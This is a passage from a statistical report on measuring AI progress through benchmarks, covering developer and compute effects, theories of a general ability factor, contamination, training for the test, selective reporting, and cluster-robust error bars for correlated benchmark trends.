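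Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated more of these influences in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the scores on estimated training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

| Source of differences in MMLU-Pro scores | Share of variance, depending on the models included |
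|---|---|
| Training compute | 32–45% |
| Developer | 14–34% |
| Progress shared by all developers | 3–10% |
| Individual model | 32–47% |

Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Progress shared across the industry was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the whole period. Differences between individual models were much larger. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On the hardest MATH problems the factor was 186, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

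Compute mattered more at the frontier, where it accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period (Llama 2 70B) and 88% in the last (GPT-4.5), but these are only two models. The compute estimate also omits reinforcement learning, so any benefit from that training counts towards the developer or the individual model.

These results explain scores on one benchmark at a time, not why benchmarks correlate. To investigate that, an analyst could fit the same regression to each of two benchmarks, then correlate the variation in scores that compute, date and developer don't explain. A strong remaining correlation would mean that something about individual models, such as their data or later training, raises both scores. A weak one would suggest that compute, date and developer account for most of the correlation between the benchmarks.

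### One ability or many separate efforts

Correlations between skills can't distinguish the "deep" world described by Epoch AI, with one underlying ability, from the "contingent" world of many separate efforts. Suppose an AI model's level in each skill depends on its developer's total budget, plus how much the developer favours that skill. If budgets account for three quarters of the variance in every skill, each pair of skills correlates at 0.75. If one underlying ability takes the place of the budget, the example describes the deep world and the correlation is still 0.75.

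In Epoch AI's "Claudiness" analysis, the first principal component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The 12 most heavily weighted benchmarks had similar weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, although they covered subjects as different as graduate science, computer-aided design and software repair. This pattern would appear whether the benchmarks measure one general ability or separate abilities that improve together with time, compute or developer effort.

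The second component, which reflects Claude models' relative strength in multi-step tasks and weakness in vision and mathematics, was on the borderline of what chance would produce. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A fixed difference between developers is hard to explain if they can all raise only one ability. Epoch AI thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities. But models from one developer also share data, methods and sometimes a base model, so they could have similar strengths that nobody planned.

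Epoch AI's later work, *Domain-specific ECI*, describes separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty from the general index but recalculates each model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does better at mathematics than its overall results suggest.

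Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the software advantage had lasted through most generations of Claude. That persistence gives some support to the contingent view. The mathematics gap may be closing, as the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index. A narrowing gap would fit either view, because Anthropic may have put more effort into mathematics, or improvements elsewhere may have carried over.

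The subject indices can't show whether mathematics and software have improved at the same speed, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the pace of the general index. They also share benchmarks with that index, which makes a model's strengths and weaknesses look smaller than they are.

### General factors without a single cause

Psychologists have faced the same problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Krakauer explains that several later theories accept the correlations but reject a single cause.

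In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, every test draws on many small, independent elements, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. For a language model, the elements might include vocabulary, facts, arithmetic and keeping track of a long prompt. If each test uses a random 70% of a large pool of equally important elements, any two tests correlate at about 0.7. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, even though no single element affects every test.

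In their 2016 process overlap theory, Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway added that many kinds of test require some of the same processes, which can limit performance on all of them. For example, a model that often misreads instructions will lose marks in history, coding and mathematics. Fixing that weakness would raise every curve without improving the model's knowledge of any subject.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. Suppose there are two abilities, and each ends up at its own independent starting potential plus half the level of the other. They will correlate at 0.8. In general, if each adds *m* times its level to the other, the correlation is

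$$\frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

A language model could work this way if learning to program made it better at logic, and better logic then helped it learn to program.

These theories fall between the deep and contingent views on whether progress will extend to an untested task. If the sampling theory is right, that depends on how many elements the task shares with tasks developers already train for, and if mutualism is right, on which other abilities help with the task.

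### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders rarely know what is unusual for a model, because developers don't disclose all their training data. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also tend to attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test.

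Changing the training directly would provide stronger evidence. A researcher could start with identical copies of a model, give each the same amount of extra training in a different subject, and test all of them on every subject. The researcher could also train a model from scratch with more compute but leave out one subject. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Extra training in mathematics only | More compute, but one subject left out |
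|---|---|---|
| One ability | Most subjects improve | The omitted subject improves too |
| Separate efforts | Only mathematics improves | The omitted subject barely improves |
| Shared elements | Subjects improve according to their overlap with mathematics | The omitted subject improves according to its overlap with the rest |
| Mutualism | Mathematics improves first, then helps other subjects as their training continues | The omitted subject lags and slows those that depend on it |

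Several groups have run small versions of the first experiment with reinforcement learning. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on algorithmic tasks and found that their performance improved by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry, neither of which was included in that training. Training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8%, although the models remained poor at the games. These gains would not occur if the abilities were completely separate.

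Other studies found that the gains spread unevenly. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other subjects, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on the same subject. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics, but improving its logic or puzzle-solving mostly required training on that subject. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse.

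Taken at face value, these results count against both extremes and better fit the theories of shared elements or mutualism. But the two studies that included mathematics training and puzzles disagree, perhaps because they used different puzzles or starting models. The easy gains in mathematics may also reflect earlier learning, since *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests that training in other subjects draws out what models already knew about mathematics, coding and science. If so, the extra training may mainly teach a general habit, such as working through a problem before answering.

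To help test this, a control copy of the model could get as much reinforcement learning as the copy trained on logic, but earn rewards only for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. If its mathematics scores rose just as much, the transfer would have little to do with logic. Repeating the experiment with several base models would show whether the results depend on what each had already learned.

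These experiments changed only the last stage of training, so they can't show how abilities develop during the much longer first stage. Leaving a subject out of that first stage is expensive, and only developers can do it at the scale of a frontier model. Outsiders could still learn something from partial disclosures. For instance, if Anthropic published how its mathematics training changed before Claude Opus 4.6, outsiders could check whether the narrower gap followed extra work on mathematics.

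## Checking for contamination, training for the test and selective reporting

Time, compute and developer effort can raise many scores at once by making models better. Contamination, training for the test and selective reporting can also make many scores rise together, but those scores then overstate how much models have improved. Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data. Training for the test means training a model on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but doesn't contain its questions. Selective reporting means publishing only favourable results.

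| Source of inflation | Benchmarks it raises together | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Those built from the same public material | Search the training data, get the model to recite questions, or compare public questions with fresh ones |
| Training for the test | Those with the same format or type of task | Give every model the same practice before testing, or change the format |
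| Selective reporting | Those in one developer's announcement or on one leaderboard | Have an outsider run a fixed list of tests and publish every result |

Score inflation distorts the apparent rate of progress only if it changes from one generation of models to the next. If every model gains five points from leaked questions, the curve is higher but no steeper. Changing inflation is plausible for an old benchmark, because copies of its questions spread across the internet each year. Error bars don't reveal this bias because they measure only chance variation.

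### Why factor analysis cannot find a bias shared by all benchmarks

Let θ be a model's ability and *b* the amount by which leaks, practice or selection inflate its results. If every benchmark responds to inflation in the same way as it responds to ability, model *m*'s score on benchmark *k* is

$$s_{mk} = a_k(\theta_m + b_m) + e_{mk}$$

where *a* is the benchmark's loading and *e* is its own error. Factor analysis can recover only the sum θ + *b*, because the two terms never appear apart. Suppose ability rises by 1 unit a year and inflation by 0.5. The general factor then rises by 1.5 units a year, and the correlations and loadings are the same as if ability itself had risen that fast.

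Factor analysis is more likely to detect a bias that affects only some benchmarks, because that bias can form a separate, smaller factor. But a large general factor does not guarantee sound scores. In the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, the first principal component explained 95% of the variance across 23 tasks, even though faulty software settings had badly distorted some of the scores.

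### Leaked questions

Developers can search their own training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Such a search can't rule out leaks in training data it doesn't cover. Outsiders can't run one without access to the data, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public statistics on overlap between training and test data.

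Outsiders can try to get a model to recite the benchmark instead. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, its August 2024 benchmark of 500 software repairs from 12 public Python projects. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with up to 15 turns per problem to draw out what each had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too.

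If a model can recite a problem, it has seen that problem before, but this doesn't show how much its score rose as a result. OpenAI's best evidence of the effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record score had gained in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI doesn't show that leaks produced that gain, but leaks could raise scores by as much as six months of progress did.

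The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct repairs or checked for requirements missing from the problem description. If solving these problems required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Near that limit, a higher score may reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

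Epoch AI earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also reports that a major upgrade to its test software in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and by default plots only results from the new version, because a curve combining old and new results would show a jump caused by the software, not by better models. In October 2026 it launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

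#### Comparing public questions with fresh ones

If a model does much better on public questions than on fresh or private ones of the same kind, it may be reproducing answers from its training data. The comparison needs a control, because the fresh or private questions may be harder. Suppose a new model scores 80% on public questions and 74% on fresh ones, while an older model whose training data can't include either set scores 50% and 45%. The fresh questions seem to be about five points harder, so contamination may explain only one point of the new model's six-point drop.

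Small sets of fresh questions give imprecise estimates. With 500 public questions and 100 fresh ones, the 95% confidence interval for the new model's six-point drop runs from about −3 to 15 points. A comparison this small could miss a leak that raises scores by as much as a year of progress does on a slow-moving benchmark.

After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning method found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. These leaks may grow, however, because the benchmark's problems are public too. Good results on fresh questions also can't rule out training for the test, because fresh questions usually keep the format of the old ones.

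### Training for the test

The clearest early evidence comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The study covered 56 base models, which have had no separate training to follow instructions. With equal training compute, models released after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

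Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice examples before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Measured progress in performance per unit of compute since November 2023 fell by a factor of six. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, and one moved by 21.

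Leaked questions can't easily explain the newer models' lead, because the lead depended on the question format. Testers usually score ARC and HellaSwag, two older benchmarks, by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no clear advantage in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. Newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which raises scores on every benchmark that uses them.

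Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a form of practice that needs almost no training data. A model first learns the format from one question with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's other questions without seeing their answers, earning a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Models that developers had trained further in mathematics reportedly outscored their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by an average of 27 points. The gap nearly vanished after all the models, including the base model, had this practice. Part of the original gap may come from differences in test settings, since Wang and Heckel took the original scores from several earlier papers.

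The practice could have taught the models the benchmark's particular questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost the same on both halves, which makes this explanation unlikely.

Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at first on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, but after practice they scored about as well as doctors.

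### Whether learning the task is a real gain

A model that has learned a task is better at it, which is a real gain for someone who needs that task done. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that training for the tested task is legitimate. They compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not prohibit. Whether the gain supports a broader claim depends on how far it carries over to other tasks.

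Some gains barely carry over to other formats or tasks. The newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when the format changed, so they had not learned noticeably more of the facts that MMLU is meant to test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models with varying shares of data from the voting site Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve results on other tasks.

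Other gains remain after every model has had the same practice. Wang and Heckel found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's output, kept its lead under these conditions. That lead is hard to explain by familiarity alone.

Equal scores after practice don't prove equal ability either. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After training, larger models had almost no advantage on the kinds of experiments they had trained on, but they kept most of their advantage on unseen experiments. Similarly, the newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study may have had strengths that MMLU and GSM8K could not reveal. However, models with more training compute still scored higher after practice, so the study's adjustment did not erase every difference.

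The reply is weakest when the claim is about how fast AI is improving. A developer gains only once from teaching its models the multiple-choice format. A curve that covers the period when most developers did this will therefore include a one-time jump, and anyone who extends the curve forward is assuming that the jump will keep repeating.

### Selective reporting

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If the versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score out of two will be on average 0.56 standard errors above the versions' true score, and the best out of 27 will be about 2.0 standard errors above it.

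Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. The site let a few developers do this and withhold the scores they didn't like. To see how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, luck alone would add an average of about 6 points to the better score of two identical copies and about 22 to the best of 27.

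Choosing the best of several versions raises the rating more when the versions really differ, and some of that gain is genuine. Two versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they describe its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the ratings of the identical copies don't depend on their judgement.

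The number of private versions is usually unknown, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many there could be before a published lead was no longer credible. This depends on how similar the versions are, because chance affects the scores of near-identical models in mostly the same way. Under the assumptions they tried, 27 related versions required the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

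They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even without any hidden versions. Neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to have close scores, so little can be inferred from this about progress over several years. But it does mean a new model taking first place by a narrow margin is very weak evidence of improvement.

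Developers can also inflate the average result in an announcement by choosing which benchmarks to publish. Suppose a model takes 20 tests, and its scores typically differ by 3 points from what its ability would predict. If the developer publishes only the 10 scores that are highest relative to those predictions, their average will be about 2.4 points too high. An outsider can avoid this by choosing the tests before seeing any scores.

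### Why stable rankings do not confirm a rate

Removing suspect benchmarks from a capability scale can leave models in the same order but change how fast they appear to improve, so checking the order, as people often do, is a poor check on speed. Suppose five models released a year apart score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, but score 10, 20, 25, 28 and 30 without the suspect benchmarks. The order is the same, but the average gain falls from 10 points a year to 5, and progress slows over time instead of staying steady.

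*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a real case while estimating how much the price of a given level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. The paper combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale for 782 models. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, connect older and newer models on the scale.

Zhu checked whether each anchor worked differently for models released in different years. If a benchmark's answers had leaked, for example, later models might score higher on it than their other results would predict. Of the nine anchors with enough data, Zhu flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Removing them barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation of 0.998 across 496 models). The effect on the price index was much larger, though it depended on how Zhu handled uncertainty in the capability estimates.

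| Treatment of the capability estimates | Annual fall with all anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards typical values | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

These rates are in logarithms, so 0.89 means that prices fell by 59% a year and 0.38 means 32%. The last row uses the method Zhu had chosen in advance, and its interval includes zero. The case for a large change therefore rests on the other two methods.

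The equation behind the index explains how the order can stay the same while the rate changes:

$$\text{change in index} = \text{change in average log price} - \beta \times \text{change in average capability}$$

Here β is how much more a model costs for each extra unit of capability. Removing the six anchors barely affected the measured gain in average capability, which was 1.48 standard deviations with them and 1.55 without. But it changed the distances between individual models, which reduced the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48 when Zhu took the estimates at face value. A rate calculated from a capability scale can therefore change a lot when anchors are removed, but this result doesn't show that capability grew more slowly.

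The flags are also uncertain because they could reflect other differences between older and newer models, such as training for the test. Zhu had planned to rely mainly on a different check, which compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. Only three anchors had enough data for that check, and it flagged all three, none of which were among the six already flagged. Of the ten anchors, only MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, was flagged by neither check.

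Both checks compare each benchmark with a scale that the anchors define. If most anchors were inflated, an uninflated one could look like the exception. If all were inflated equally, neither check would detect the inflation.

### A procedure for testing a measured rate

1. Before looking at the trend, record when each benchmark became public, where its questions came from, what format it uses, and who reported each score.
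2. Write down a rule for flagging exposed benchmarks. It could include evidence that models can recite the questions, a gap between public and fresh questions, or a lead that disappears when the format changes.
3. Fit the capability scale and the trend with all benchmarks, then refit both without the flagged ones. Use the same models each time, and define the unit the same way, for example as the gap between two particular models.
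4. Compare the order of the models, the slope of the trend, and any apparent speeding up or slowing down. Calculate an interval for the difference between the two slopes.
5. Repeat the exercise many times, removing the same number of unflagged benchmarks of similar age and difficulty. Removing six of ten anchors could change a slope even if all ten were clean.
6. Where possible, fit the trend again using only private or fresh questions run by an outside tester.

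If removing the flagged benchmarks changes the slope much more than the random removals do, the measured speed depends on suspect evidence, and anyone who publishes it should report the figures with and without those benchmarks. If the slope barely changes, leaks confined to the flagged benchmarks probably don't explain it. Inflation shared by every benchmark would still go undetected, so the last step matters even when the earlier ones find no problem.

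## Computing error bars for correlated benchmark trends

Even uncontaminated benchmarks leave the speed of progress uncertain, because a different set of benchmarks would have shown a different average gain. An error bar should reflect how much that average could vary from one set to another. The usual formula treats every benchmark as independent, so it makes the error bar too short when benchmarks of the same type improve at similar speeds.

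Researchers face the same problem in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from many studies. A study often reports several results from the same participants but rarely reports how strongly those results correlate. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010) introduced robust variance estimation (RVE) for this situation in *Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates*. RVE gives valid standard errors when results within a study are correlated in an unknown way, provided there are enough studies and they are independent of one another.

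An analyst can apply RVE to benchmarks by treating each benchmark's yearly gain as one result (an "effect size") and each type of benchmark as one study. This use borrows the method from meta-analysis, and nobody appears to have published an RVE analysis of trends across AI benchmarks. The nearest examples have other purposes. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses cluster-robust standard errors to combine experiments on people working with AI. Hardy and colleagues used a meta-analytic regression to summarise how well their statistical models fitted repeated samples of questions.

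### An example with 12 benchmarks

Suppose 12 benchmarks fall into four types, with three of each. For each benchmark, the analyst converts scores to logits, fits a straight line to them over time and takes the slope as the yearly gain. These gains are invented:

| Type | Yearly gains in logits | Average | Sum of residuals | Sum squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.425 | 2.031 |
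| Coding | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.225 | 0.051 |
| Knowledge | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | −1.275 | 1.626 |
| Agent tasks | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.375 | 0.141 |

The average gain is 1.025 logits per year, enough to raise a score from 50% to 74%. A benchmark's residual is its gain minus this average.

If the 12 gains are independent, the analyst squares each residual separately and adds the squares to get 1.3625. Dividing by 11 × 12 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval is 0.80 to 1.25.

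RVE adds the residuals within each type and then squares each sum. Deviations in the same direction therefore add up, as in mathematics, where all three benchmarks improved faster than average. The four squared sums total 3.85. Dividing by 12² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.16, which a correction for the small number of types raises to 0.19. With four types there are 3 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average, from 0.42 to 1.63.

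A benchmark score that starts at 50% would reach between 69% and 78% after a year under the first interval, and between 60% and 84% under the second.

The 12 results provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, calculated as 12 × (0.10/0.19)² using the unrounded values of 0.10 and 0.19. This is slightly below four because the ordinary formula also underestimates how much gains vary, since it divides by 11 as if the 12 results were independent.

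Adding more benchmarks of the same four types would hardly help. With 30 benchmarks of each type and the same averages, the ordinary standard error would fall to 0.03, but the clustered one would remain at 0.19. *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) notes that the theory behind RVE depends on having many studies rather than large ones.

These intervals describe the average gain across a wider set of benchmark types, of which these four types are a sample. Someone interested only in these 12 benchmarks already knows their average gain, apart from measurement error in each score.

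### The general formula

The calculation above is a special case of a regression. Let the clusters, which are groups of results expected to share errors, be numbered *j* = 1 to *m*. The model for cluster *j* is

$$T_j = X_j\beta + \varepsilon_j$$

Here *T* contains the cluster's gains and ε contains their errors. *X* has one row per benchmark and one column per explanatory variable, and β contains the *p* coefficients to estimate. If the analyst wants only an average gain, *X* is a single column of ones. More columns could record whether a benchmark's questions are public or whether it uses multiple choice, and their coefficients would estimate how gains differ with these features.

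Weighted least squares gives the estimate *b*:

$$b = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} X_j'W_jX_j\right)^{-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m} X_j'W_jT_j$$

*W* holds the weights that the analyst assigns to the results in cluster *j*, and a prime swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The robust variance of *b* is

$$V = \left(\sum_{j} X_j'W_jX_j\right)^{-1}\left(\sum_{j} X_j'W_jA_je_je_j'A_j'W_jX_j\right)\left(\sum_{j} X_j'W_jX_j\right)^{-1}$$

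where *e* lists the cluster's residuals and *A* is a small-sample correction. Statisticians call this a sandwich formula because two identical outer terms surround the middle one. A coefficient's standard error is the square root of its entry on the diagonal of *V*. In the example, all the weights are 1, each outer term is 1/12, and the middle term without the correction is 3.85, the sum of the squared totals in the table.

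The product of *e* and *e*′ multiplies every residual in a cluster by every other. This gives a very rough estimate of how the errors in one cluster vary together, but RVE works as long as the average over clusters is accurate, so the analyst doesn't have to know the correlations in advance.

### Choosing the weights

The ideal weights depend on the unknown correlations, so the analyst chooses weights using a working model, an approximate description of how the errors are related. A poor working model makes *b* less precise, but the standard errors are still valid if there are enough clusters. Fisher and Tipton (2015) describe two working models in *robumeta*.

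The correlated-effects model suits results that share measurement errors, such as gains calculated from the same models' scores. It gives each result in cluster *j* the weight

$$w_j = \frac{1}{k_j(\bar v_j + \tau^2)}$$

where *k* is the number of results in the cluster, *v̄* is the average squared standard error of those results, and τ² is the variance of true average gains between clusters. Dividing by *k* prevents a type from gaining influence merely because people have built many benchmarks for it. To estimate τ², the analyst has to assume a correlation within clusters. The software's default is 0.8, but Fisher and Tipton say that the choice usually makes little difference.

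The hierarchical-effects model suits results with separate measurement errors whose true values are related. Its weight is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{v_{ij} + \tau^2 + \omega^2}$$

where ω² is the variance of true gains within a cluster. Benchmark gains probably have both kinds of dependence. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021), in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, combine the two models for such cases. In the 12-benchmark example, all these models give equal weights if every gain is measured equally precisely.

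### Correcting for a small number of clusters

A fitted average is always closer to the data than the true average is, so residuals are smaller than the errors they estimate. In the example, this makes the uncorrected variance 25% too low on average. With 40 equal clusters, it would be only 2.5% too low.

The simplest correction multiplies the variance by *m*/(*m* − *p*), which is 4/3 here. A more accurate one, called CR2, adjusts each cluster according to its influence on the result. For the correlated-effects model, it uses

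$$A_j = (I - H_{jj})^{-1/2}, \qquad H_{jj} = X_j\left(\sum_{i} X_i'W_iX_i\right)^{-1}X_j'W_j$$

*I* is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *H* measures how strongly the cluster's own results determine its fitted values, so a more influential cluster gets a larger correction. In the example, every entry of *H* is 1/12. The correction multiplies each type's sum of residuals by 1/√(1 − 3/12), or about 1.15, so the square of that sum is multiplied by 4/3. The two corrections give the same result only because the four types have equal influence.

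CR2 removes the bias exactly if the working model is right. It needs this model even though the purpose of RVE is to avoid relying on one. But simulations reviewed in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) show that CR2 removes much of the bias even when the model is wrong, and the model matters less as the number of clusters grows.

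The corrected standard error is still uncertain, because it comes from only four types. Tipton (2015), in *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression*, adapted an existing remedy, the Satterthwaite approximation, to RVE. It sets the degrees of freedom to

$$df = \frac{(\sum\lambda)^2}{\sum\lambda^2}$$

where the λ are eigenvalues that show how many independent contributions the variance estimate contains. This has the same form as effective dimensionality. For an average over *m* equal clusters it gives *m* − 1, or 3 in the example. Unequal clusters give fewer, and each regression coefficient has its own value.

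Fisher and Tipton report that the approximation is reliable above 4 degrees of freedom, and the example has fewer. Because its clusters are equal, the RVE interval is the same as an ordinary *t* interval for the four type averages. It would be exact if those averages were independent draws from one normal distribution, but four numbers are too few to check that.

### Choosing the clusters

The analyst has to choose the clusters before applying the formula, and this is the hardest part of the analysis. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that clusters that are too small separate related results and make the standard errors too low, and that making clusters too large leaves few of them, so the intervals become wide and unreliable.

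Clustering by **benchmark type** is a natural choice when the conclusion is about AI progress on many kinds of task. But the boundaries between types are debatable, and coding and agent tasks could form one cluster because both often involve running programs. In the example, merging them barely changes the standard error, which is about 0.20 with the simple correction. But the merge leaves only three clusters, and so at most 2 degrees of freedom, which widens the confidence interval to at least 0.18 to 1.87.

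A shared scoring method may make benchmarks more similar than a shared subject does. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared benchmarks using the scores of 53 models. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model to grade answers predicted their similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. The result held when a different model regraded four of the benchmarks. An analyst should therefore also try clustering by scoring method.

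One reason to cluster by developer is that a company's models share data, methods and test settings. This requires a separate gain for each developer on each benchmark, since a single industry-wide gain combines all developers. Clustering by model family is finer and makes sense if a developer's families have little in common. Models descended from the same base model should stay in one cluster even if different organisations released them.

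Clustering by **release period** accounts for events that affect many benchmarks at once, such as an unusually strong new model. The analyst might calculate gains for each quarter and put all gains from the same quarter in one cluster. But gains in neighbouring quarters are not independent. The score at the end of one quarter is also the starting score for the next, so an error that inflates one gain reduces the following one. A new training method can also speed up progress for several quarters.

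MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb for choosing clusters. One is to use the largest feasible clusters, which can be dangerous when only a few clusters remain. The safer rule is to try each reasonable clustering and report the largest standard error.

#### Clustering in two directions

Gains for several developers on several types of benchmark can be related in both ways. Two OpenAI results may share an error, and so may two mathematics results from different developers. Two-way clustering allows for both:

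$$V = V_{\text{type}} + V_{\text{developer}} - V_{\text{type and developer}}$$

The last term clusters only results that share both a type and a developer. The first two terms both include these results, so the formula subtracts them once.

Suppose four developers in the 12-benchmark example have average gains of 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the differences between developers are the same on every benchmark. With simple small-sample corrections, the standard error is 0.19 when clustering by type, 0.11 by developer and 0.20 by both. Omitting the subtracted term raises the last figure to 0.22. MacKinnon and colleagues note that this omission is sometimes justified, and it also prevents a negative variance estimate.

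The two-way result is fragile because there are so few clusters in each direction. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) warns of numerical problems when clusters are few, small or unbalanced, and proposes a test that rearranges the errors instead.

*Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) argues that clustering is appropriate only if whole clusters were sampled or received the treatment under study. Treating benchmark types as a sample is reasonable for a claim about types beyond those tested, even though nobody samples them at random. Similarly, clustering by developer is needed for a claim about AI developers in general, but not for one about only the developers in the table.

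### Few or unequal clusters

Error bars are usually longer with fewer clusters, because the standard error tends to be larger and the multiplier for a 95% interval also grows. The multiplier is 2.1 with 21 equal clusters, 2.6 with six, 3.2 with four and 12.7 with two.

Using a multiplier of 1.96 with few clusters makes the interval too narrow. In the example, combining it with the uncorrected standard error gives an interval of 0.70 to 1.35. Even if the type averages were independent and normally distributed, intervals calculated this way would contain the true average only about 81% of the time. Intervals that treat all 12 gains as independent would contain it only about two thirds of the time.

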